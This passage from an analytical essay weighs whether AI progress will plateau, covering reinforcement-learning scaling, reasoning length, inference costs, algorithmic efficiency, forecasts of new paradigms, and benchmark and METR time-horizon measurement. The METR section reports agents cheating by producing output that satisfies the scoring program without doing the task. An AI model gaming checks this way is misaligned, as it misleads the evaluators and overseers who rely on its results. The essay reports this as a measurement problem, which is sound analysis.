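| Tenfold increases needed, relative to pretraining | Extra reinforcement learning for one GPT-sized gain | Time needed at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 1,000× | 4.3 years |
| 2 times as many | 10,000× | 5.7 years |
| 3 times as many (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 8.6 years |

At the same growth rate, pretraining would bring such a gain in 2.9 years. Even the most favourable of these guesses therefore implies a slowdown once reinforcement learning dominates the budget, but only Ord's makes further scaling look hopeless. Companies may scale up reinforcement learning anyway, because it teaches skills that no existing text could. Ord expects them to settle on a mixture of the two, with some return to pretraining.

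### Longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also enables models to use longer reasoning well. Ord (2025) estimated that longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks, and better answers at the same length accounted for the rest. Scores typically rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times more reasoning, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. These gains can't continue indefinitely, even on tasks where models are far from a perfect score.

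Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, looked for the point where extra work stops helping. They gave agents long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, with the tools for every kind of task available at once. If an agent tried to finish before its record of the task reached a set length, they told it to keep working. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the gains were statistically reliable up to 112,000 tokens but not between 112,000 and 128,000.

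Some agents found the right answer early and lost it as the record grew. In separate tests, the researchers had agents summarise their progress before each turn and gave them feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised scores, but neither method prevented the levelling off.

They then had the agents make several independent attempts. With four attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one was correct rose by about half. But the agents often failed to choose the correct one, and GPT-5 was generally a worse judge than the agents were. More attempts therefore helped much less than they would have with a reliable checker.

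This is good evidence that developers cannot get better results just by making an agent work longer. It is weaker evidence about the limits of today's best systems, because the models were mostly from 2025 and the experiment excluded methods that compress the record as it grows. The experiment also forced agents to continue when they would otherwise have stopped, which is a poor way to use compute. OpenAI's far larger Navier–Stokes run succeeded, though on a problem where a computer could check the final proof.

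### Whether the cost of running models persists

Even if longer reasoning keeps working, someone has to pay for it every time a model is used. A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over all its users, but twice as many users need twice as much reasoning. Ord thinks this weakens the cycle in which revenue from one model pays for a larger one. Many consumers pay around \$1 a day for AI. If a GPT-sized gain took 1,000 times more reasoning, and prices rose in proportion, they would pay \$1,000 a day. He doubts that most would pay much more than \$10, although some businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times today's price. One reply in the discussion was that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, so customers should be willing to pay more.

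In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to compare AI's hourly cost with human wages, dividing the cost of an AI's attempt at a task by the time a person would take. A human software engineer cost about \$120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about \$13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but \$120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost \$350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. However, the chart covers few models, and Ord suspects that its prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

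Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising AI costs are often harmless. A two-day job also costs more than a two-hour job when a person does it, so the rise is a problem only if AI's cost grows as a share of the human cost. According to the article, this share probably stayed mostly the same in 2025 while tasks got longer, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so the distinction does not answer his argument. The dispute is about what the costs were, and METR's chart weakly supports Ord.

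A stronger reply, from Epoch AI, is that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as chips get cheaper and small models learn to imitate large ones. At that rate, an ability that first costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two to three years. The trend may look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate large ones often do better on benchmarks than on other work.

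Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is mostly describing the newest abilities and Epoch AI the older ones. Suppose each year's new abilities initially cost ten times as much as the previous year's, and the cost of each ability then falls tenfold a year. Abilities that appear in year one become affordable in year two, and those that appear in year three become affordable in year six. Affordable AI then advances at half the pace of the best AI. If the starting cost does not rise, affordable AI stays a fixed time behind the best AI but advances just as fast. Settling the disagreement would require measuring how the starting cost changes from one generation of models to the next.

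### How fast efficiency improves

Better algorithms and data could make up for some of the slowdown in compute. Estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for the same performance range from about threefold to 60-fold:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
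| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | About 3× | The falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | About 4× | A personal guess |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16–60× | Catching up with existing abilities, including training after pretraining, 2023–2025 |

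*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects the lower estimates of algorithmic progress, which agree closely although they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* favours a several-fold improvement each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates almost tenfold.

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It also measures catching up with the best models, which is easier than moving ahead of them. A small model can learn from a large model's output, and the usual count of the small model's training compute excludes the compute the large one needed. Some of the gain may also come from longer reasoning, which shifts compute from training to use, or from training aimed at the benchmarks. The higher figures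 are useful for predicting how soon cheap models will match today's best, but they probably exaggerate how much efficiency helps the best models improve.

Better algorithms may also depend on having more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern network one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a combined gain of less than tenfold, and published estimates for others contributed a further factor of less than ten.

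Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, to transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute typical in 2017, the gap was 77-fold. So even if nobody invented anything after the transformer, algorithms would appear to improve every year as compute grew if they were measured against an LSTM, but not if they were measured against the transformer.

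In their reconstruction, the transformer and the later switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. But their largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the result to modern models requires a very long extrapolation. They also did not test data quality, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most recent progress. If the reconstruction is right, much of the measured gain in efficiency would stop when compute stopped growing.

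### What slower compute growth would do

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold and efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute grows 4.5-fold. Progress on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, falls to

$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 15} \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of its former rate. A step that used to take one year would take about 1 year and 10 months.

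The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that each tenfold increase may bring a different gain in capability, or that a shortage of text or checkable tasks could make extra compute less useful. Above all, it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, although researchers need compute to test new methods, and many that work in small networks fail in large ones.

Whitfill and colleagues take this dependence to its limit. In their model, the only input to efficiency research is compute for experiments, so efficiency growth is eventually proportional to compute growth. A fall from 5-fold to 1.5-fold cuts compute growth to 25% of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency growth falls by the same proportion, from 3-fold to about 1.3-fold a year, and so does progress as a whole:

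| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Pace afterwards if efficiency growth continues | Pace afterwards if efficiency depends entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 56% | 25% |
| 10× a year | 69% | 25% |
| 60× a year | 79% | 25% |

Very fast efficiency growth would therefore soften the slowdown only if it could continue without more compute. Efficiency growth probably depends on both compute and researchers' work. If each accounts for half of a threefold yearly gain, and researchers' work keeps growing at its old rate, progress falls to 40% of its former pace. Whitfill and colleagues leave research work out, which excludes the possibility that AI could do enough of it to keep efficiency rising on a fixed stock of chips.

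With OpenAI's spending forecasts as input, the model's projected date for AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the remaining progress they require comes after compute growth slows.

To check the model, they compared time horizons within two families of language models. Models in each family used similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. As predicted, horizons rose fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale, though there were signs of flattening among the largest models. They do not regard this as decisive.

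The forecast started from a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months. METR's figures for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview imply that they doubled at least once every four and a half months between March 2023 and March 2026, so the forecast's dates are probably too late. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, it cannot explain the faster doubling on its own. One possible explanation, from Ord's account of reinforcement learning, is that companies were scaling it up cheaply from a very small base. In that case, time horizons should grow more slowly once the cheap increases run out, even if total compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

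## The case that a plateau would be short because a new approach would follow

A ceiling or slowdown in the current paradigm delays human-level AI only until a better one replaces it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that many sceptics overlook this when they conclude that human-level AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He said they don't ask how big a change it needs or how often researchers make one that big.

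He pictures the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer, so someone who doubts that they will lead to human-level AI has to say where on the tree it would branch off. LeCun accepts deep learning but thinks language models are the wrong branch, which suggests that the missing advance is about as big as the transformer. For someone who doubts deep learning itself, the missing advance is at least as big as deep learning.

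### The Lindy calculation

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If $t$ years have passed since the last advance of the right size, the chance of waiting more than $x$ further years is

$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

Nine years after the transformer, the formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance as big will arrive within three years, by 2029, and an even chance that it will arrive within nine, by 2035. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the one-in-four chance comes at about 5 years and the even chance at 16. Alexander points out that three to five years is roughly how long believers in language models expect to need. But the formula leaves a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 81 years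 away.

An earlier Astral Codex Ten post explains the reasoning with a geyser. A visitor who reads that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect it to erupt in the next hour, because that would mean they had arrived at the very end of an enormous gap between eruptions. A visitor who arrives at a random time has a 25% chance of being in the last quarter of the gap, and in that case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time since the last eruption.

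The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned in the same way about the Berlin Wall when he visited it in 1969. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves finds some truth in Gott's rule but denies that it works universally. In a 2008 follow-up, Caves argues that a randomly timed visit does not justify any prediction from a known age. Before visitors learn how old something is, they can treat their visit as falling at a random point in its lifetime, but afterwards the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bus that comes every 20 minutes. Someone who has waited 17 minutes should expect it soon, rather than in another 17 minutes.

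Alexander's formula is exactly right if the chance that a gap lasts longer than $L$ years is proportional to $1/L$. He makes this assumption in an earlier post, where he admits that he doesn't know what it means for AI. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technology might last, assumes that the average remaining life, rather than the median, is proportional to age. If the average remaining life equals the age $t$, the chance of waiting more than $x$ further years is $t^2/(t+x)^2$, and the median wait after nine years is 3.7 years instead of nine. Both versions are called Lindy's law, and nothing known about AI favours one over the other.

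### Which past advances to count

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten tested the rule on past breakthroughs. In 2007, 40 years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a median wait of another 40 years and a 7% chance of a wait as short as the actual one, since deep learning arrived in about three years. In 2011, it would have given a median of one year, but the transformer took six, and the rule gave a 14% chance of a longer wait than that. Two misses don't refute forecasts this wide, but a rule whose median drops from 40 years to one within four years isn't much of a guide.

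The choice of landmark matters just as much. If long reasoning, which arrived in 2024, counts as an advance of the right size, the median wait is two years. One commenter thought that human-level AI might need analogue computers, because the brain is analogue, and that this would be a bigger change than digital computing. With digital computing as the landmark, the median wait is about 80 years.

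The landmark list also has gaps. Several commenters wanted to add backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter contributed to an error, which became widely known around 1986. One commenter replied that the aim is to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, with more weight on recent ones. That method is better, but it no longer relies on a single elapsed interval.

Backpropagation, deep learning and the transformer make three large advances in the 59 years since 1967, or about one every 20 years. If such advances arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one within $x$ years is $1 - e^{-x/20}$. This counts any large advance, though, and the next one may not supply what AI lacks. If only half of them would, the right kind comes once every 40 years:

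| Assumption | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Lindy's law, from deep learning | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| One large advance every 20 years | 5.8 years | 13.9 years | 39% |
| As above, but only half supply what is missing | 11.5 years | 27.7 years | 22% |

Alexander's broad conclusion is better supported than his formula. Even the least favourable row gives more than a one-in-five chance that a new approach is invented within a decade, so a sceptic about language models can't safely assume that human-level AI is many decades away. But his 25% chance within three to five years is at the optimistic end. These figures are also only for inventing a new approach, so the chance that a successor reaches human level by a given date, $r'$ in the earlier formula, has to be lower.

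### Whether ideas get harder to find

Assuming a constant rate of advances may be too optimistic if researchers find the easy ideas first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Alexander accepts that ideas get harder to find, but says that fields also attract more researchers, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and he expects AI itself to contribute to the research. He therefore treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait.

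That seems too confident, since a field cannot keep multiplying its researchers indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues suggest AI could continue the growth in researchers. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the rate they use, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. But this assumes each one is as good as a human researcher. If the current paradigm has a ceiling below that level, 18 times as many copies may help with only part of the work.

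### Chips, data and software

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks a successor to the transformer would need less time because most of those years went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If somebody invents a new approach in 2030, a leading company could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

The low cost of experiments supports his view. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, estimated that a human brain performs roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about \$200,000 at the time and might cost \$30,000 five years later. For the price of one training run of $10^{27}$ operations, a company could run more than 3,000 experiments of this size. Even so, the commenter thought cheap compute alone should not raise the chance of human-level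 AI within ten years above about 25%.

Existing chips would suit some successors much better than others. Genewein and colleagues mention approaches that learn mainly by reinforcement from the start, or that contain an explicit world model. Today's chips could probably run these, though such approaches might need simulators or real-world interaction more than text. The researchers also list analogue computing and neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate nerve cells. A method that depended on either would have to wait for new factories, and could use little of today's data centres beyond their buildings and power supply.

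Much of the software would have to change too, but AI is already good at programming. A successor might also keep a language model as one component. It would then start with today's knowledge of law and medicine, and its developers would need to add only the missing ability. In that case, Alexander could be right that progress would resume where language models stopped and continue at the old rate.

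A successor built from scratch would probably start at a lower level. In the earlier example, a successor that starts at the old ceiling of 125 reaches human level in 18 months, but one that starts at 90 needs five years. Three and a half extra years are significant, but the uncertainty about when anyone will find the idea is much larger.

### What might replace language models

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They count continual learning, better memory and much longer inputs as evolutions, because large groups of researchers are already working on them with the leading models. A completely new architecture or training procedure would be a paradigm shift. They report fairly broad agreement that today's fixed-parameter models are not enough for AGI, and they expect AGI to need some of these evolutions.

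If the missing ability is continual learning, the Lindy calculation is probably too pessimistic, because thousands of people are already well into the search for it. If AI needs a true paradigm shift, they think forecasting is of little use. They say such shifts are likely to come in response to hitting the limits of the current paradigm, which would mean that much of the search hasn't begun.

Ruthenis, whose predictions about language models have fared badly, was less pessimistic about what would replace them. In *A Bear Case*, he guessed in March 2025 that the few remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years. He thought somebody would probably find a different approach in the 2030s, and that it might be only a slight change to the design of language models. Sutskever, in his November 2025 interview with Patel, gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Together, these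 estimates cover 2030 to 2045, which includes Alexander's medians of 2035 and 2042. But they are personal judgements and may share the same assumptions, so the agreement is weak evidence.

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, expects the biggest change. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from February 2026, he told the podcaster Liron that language models have some weaknesses that will never go away. He used to say they would plateau but now thinks that is the wrong word, because they may keep improving at other things, as chess programs keep improving at chess. He thinks language models get their power mainly from imitating human text, while people get theirs from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. He expects a "brain-like" method to replace language models "someday".

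Byrnes also thinks the change could be abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he largely accepts an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. He argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm applied everywhere, and that the instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. The algorithm should therefore be simple enough for somebody to discover. He guesses that one graphics chip from a gaming computer would be enough to run it at human level, and even to train it.

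An example in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* shows why such a method could spread quickly. To get a language model to run a restaurant, developers might collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. A brain-like system would instead learn the work as a new owner does. Developers wouldn't have to prepare training material for each occupation, so the same system could enter many occupations at once.

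Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, are rare. Commenters also objected that neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's algorithm, so there may be no reason to expect it in the next five or ten years. Another objection was that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the whole family of methods might share a limit. A further objection was that a new kind of learner might learn badly before it learned well, which would give people some warning.

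If Byrnes is right, the wait for human-level AI is almost entirely the time it takes to find the idea. AI could make little progress towards human level for 15 years and then reach it within months, so slow progress beforehand would not be evidence that it was far away. But his argument that the change would be abrupt doesn't make an early date more likely, because a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find.

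### Whether today's AI would shorten the search

AI that had plateaued below human level could still read the research literature, write the code for a new method and run experiments with little supervision. Suppose researchers have 200 untested ideas and a team needs three months to build and test one. Ten teams would take five years to test them all. If AI cut each test to a week, they would finish in 20 weeks. That could shorten the plateau by years if one of the ideas worked, but if none did, the researchers would only find that out sooner.

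Choosing or inventing the idea may be much harder for AI. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", where systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They imagine training a model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity. A better theory of learning might need a conceptual leap of that size.

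The next advance in AI may not need such a leap, though. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that most parts of the transformer existed before 2010, and current models are good at combining existing ideas. Genewein and colleagues point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use language models to search for better programs and have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions. A learning method is also a program, and a computer can score it by counting how many examples it needs to master a new task. Developers could therefore search for more efficient learning methods in a similar way.

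The weak point in this argument is that a search based on small tests might reject a method that would do best at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, for example, grew as networks got larger. Nobody could afford full-size training runs for thousands of candidates, so AI would shorten the search most if the right method already looked better in small networks.

### Where the money and researchers go

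The success of language models could delay their replacement by drawing researchers away from alternatives. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold while the share working on other approaches falls from 50% to 5%, the number working on those approaches stays the same. Byrnes told Liron that reinforcement learning outside language models had become "kind of a forgotten backwater". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says that firms that replace junior engineers with AI will later have fewer senior ones, which would matter if a plateau lasted long enough for today's experts to retire.

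Other commenters disagreed about whether alternatives lack money. One pointed out that Sutskever, LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than \$1 billion for a new company, and said all except Murati were explicitly looking for a path to AGI other than language models. Another replied that outsiders can't tell what these companies are building, and that several may rely on language models. Alexander thought investors would fund unusual ideas but that a successor was more likely to come from universities.

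He also expects companies to change course quickly if scaling fails. The leading laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume. A commenter thought the laboratories might have a year or more to prepare, because the limit would show up first in pretraining and further training would keep producing gains for a while. But smaller laboratories, which could never afford to compete on scale, have had good reason to try those proposals for years. Their failure to produce a clear replacement suggests that none of the proposals is an easy winner, although they could have missed a method that works only with a great deal of compute.

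A plateau could also cut the funding needed to switch quickly to a new approach. One commenter predicted an economic crash and a steep fall in spending on AI. Someone pointed out in reply that investors had waited when scaling seemed to stall in 2024, and that demand for existing AI would still justify more data centres. Companies with large revenues could probably pay for a search lasting a year or two, but a longer one would depend on investors' patience. Without funding, progress can stop, as it did with aircraft speed records. The earlier Astral Codex Ten post describes how new kinds of engine repeatedly replaced older ones as each reached its limit, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next kind.

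## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

AI ability has no agreed unit, so a plateau would be harder to see than the one in aircraft speed records, and people who disagree about it often cite different measurements. Those who expect fast progress mostly cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can usually score. Sceptics increasingly cite records of how often AI finishes the work people give it. Both kinds of measurement improved during 2026, but judging by benchmarks, AI can handle much longer tasks than it reliably finishes on the job.

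### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, $C$, and the benchmark's difficulty, $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fits these numbers to all the available scores at once. It can compare GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra even if they share no benchmarks, because models released between them have scores on both older and newer ones.

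According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In Epoch AI's later data, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no apparent plateau.

However, the series can't show whether gains in ability are growing or shrinking. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that no measure of AI has a unit of constant size, like the degree Celsius. Ten points on the index might separate a poor assistant from a decent one at one level, and a good mathematician from a great one at another. Lewis concludes that claims of exponential progress and claims of a wall both go beyond the data. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, and it is enough to show that the best models are still improving at something.

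One way to interpret the points is to compare them with METR's time horizons. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says that about five points have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times, or grow about sevenfold, each year. This comparison makes the index easier to interpret only if time horizons are a good guide to real work.

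### What happens when a benchmark runs out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those scores are near the highest anyone can expect. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the best models are bunched together well below that level. Only stagnation could indicate a ceiling on AI, though it could also come from an insensitive test.

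They measure the bunching by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models, with scores $s_1$ and $s_5$, to the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}$$

The index $S$ approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. On a 400-question test, $S$ is 0.86 if the first model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, and 0.96 if they score 30% and 27%. (The formula counts the 400 questions as only 20 independent ones so that very large tests don't dominate.) The second group of models is far from solving the test, yet its index is higher. A high index therefore shows that a benchmark can no longer rank the models, but finding out why requires looking at the scores.

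Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be, and keeping the questions private made little difference. Three difficult tests show how fast scores can now rise:

| Benchmark | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Almost no success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
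| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The first result comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the second from Google's announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the two mathematics scores. Those scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

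Low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a ceiling until several generations of models have failed it. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored just above zero in March 2026, but Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra doubled that in September.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show why a saturated benchmark doesn't mean that ability has levelled off. A better model could gain at most 2.4 percentage points on FrontierMath Tier 4, but up to 97 on the 68 open Erdős problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved only two. Progress would appear to stop on the first test even if it sped up on the second.

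Rapid saturation doesn't prove general ability either. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a well-known test, as Sutskever complained, and a test covers only the kinds of questions its makers could write and score. When OpenAI released its FrontierScience benchmark in December 2025, GPT-5.2 got 77% on olympiad-style science questions but 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. Both sets covered physics, chemistry and biology, so subject knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

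A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's input during long tasks.

The standard score is better for comparing models, because a rise in it is more likely to come from the model. A customer would care more about the 99.9% score, since customers buy the model and its software together. The difference between the scores matters to the dispute about a ceiling because it suggests that many of the failures came from how the system handled its record of the task. Developers could fix that without retraining the model. This supports the view that saved notes can replace some learning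 on the job, at least for a puzzle, but it is much weaker evidence about a job that lasts six months.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test has the advantage that its unit means something outside the test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a human expert needs for a task is a strong predictor of whether AI will succeed. METR therefore fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time $t$, the model's chance of success is

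$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks, which is roughly the pattern for Claude Mythos Preview. If the same curve continued, it would reach 95% on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. One model could therefore have a horizon of two working days or ten minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May 2026 that 50% is a low bar, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%.

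Estimates of long horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

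With so few long tasks, a single decision about scoring can greatly change the result. An agent may cheat, for instance by producing output that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose there are ten tasks longer than 16 hours, and an agent completes three honestly and five by cheating. Its success rate on them is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, which probably puts the horizon below 16 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon could be far above 16 hours. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. METR called neither figure robust.

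The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace of progress. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, and its estimate of recent progress rose sharply. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the change, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute, for much the same reason Ord gives.

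In November 2026, METR published a larger test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is again about tenfold a year, so the exponential trend has continued past the point where the old test became unreliable.

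The same update also tested models on work that calls for judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

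### How METR's tasks differ from a job

METR's older tasks were deliberately tidy. Second Thoughts reports that they averaged 3.2 on METR's "messiness" scale of 0 to 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledged: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee notes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and people, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

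Epoch AI raised the same problem when time horizons were about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so if AI could do most hour-long tasks, people might have stopped writing their own emails, but they hadn't. Epoch AI thought this was mainly because of limits on what AI could do, although some people also underuse it. METR's instructions supply nearly everything a worker needs, while even a short email may depend on what its author already knows about the client.

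Witkin also criticises METR's human timings, because they came from a small sample of people who were mostly peers of its staff. They were competent, but many had never seen the program they were working on. According to Naam, METR estimated that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take only one hour for the person who normally does that work.

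### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the best public evidence about real work. OpenAI estimated how long each research task its staff gave to coding agents would take a person, and how often the agents finished without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

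Success also varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

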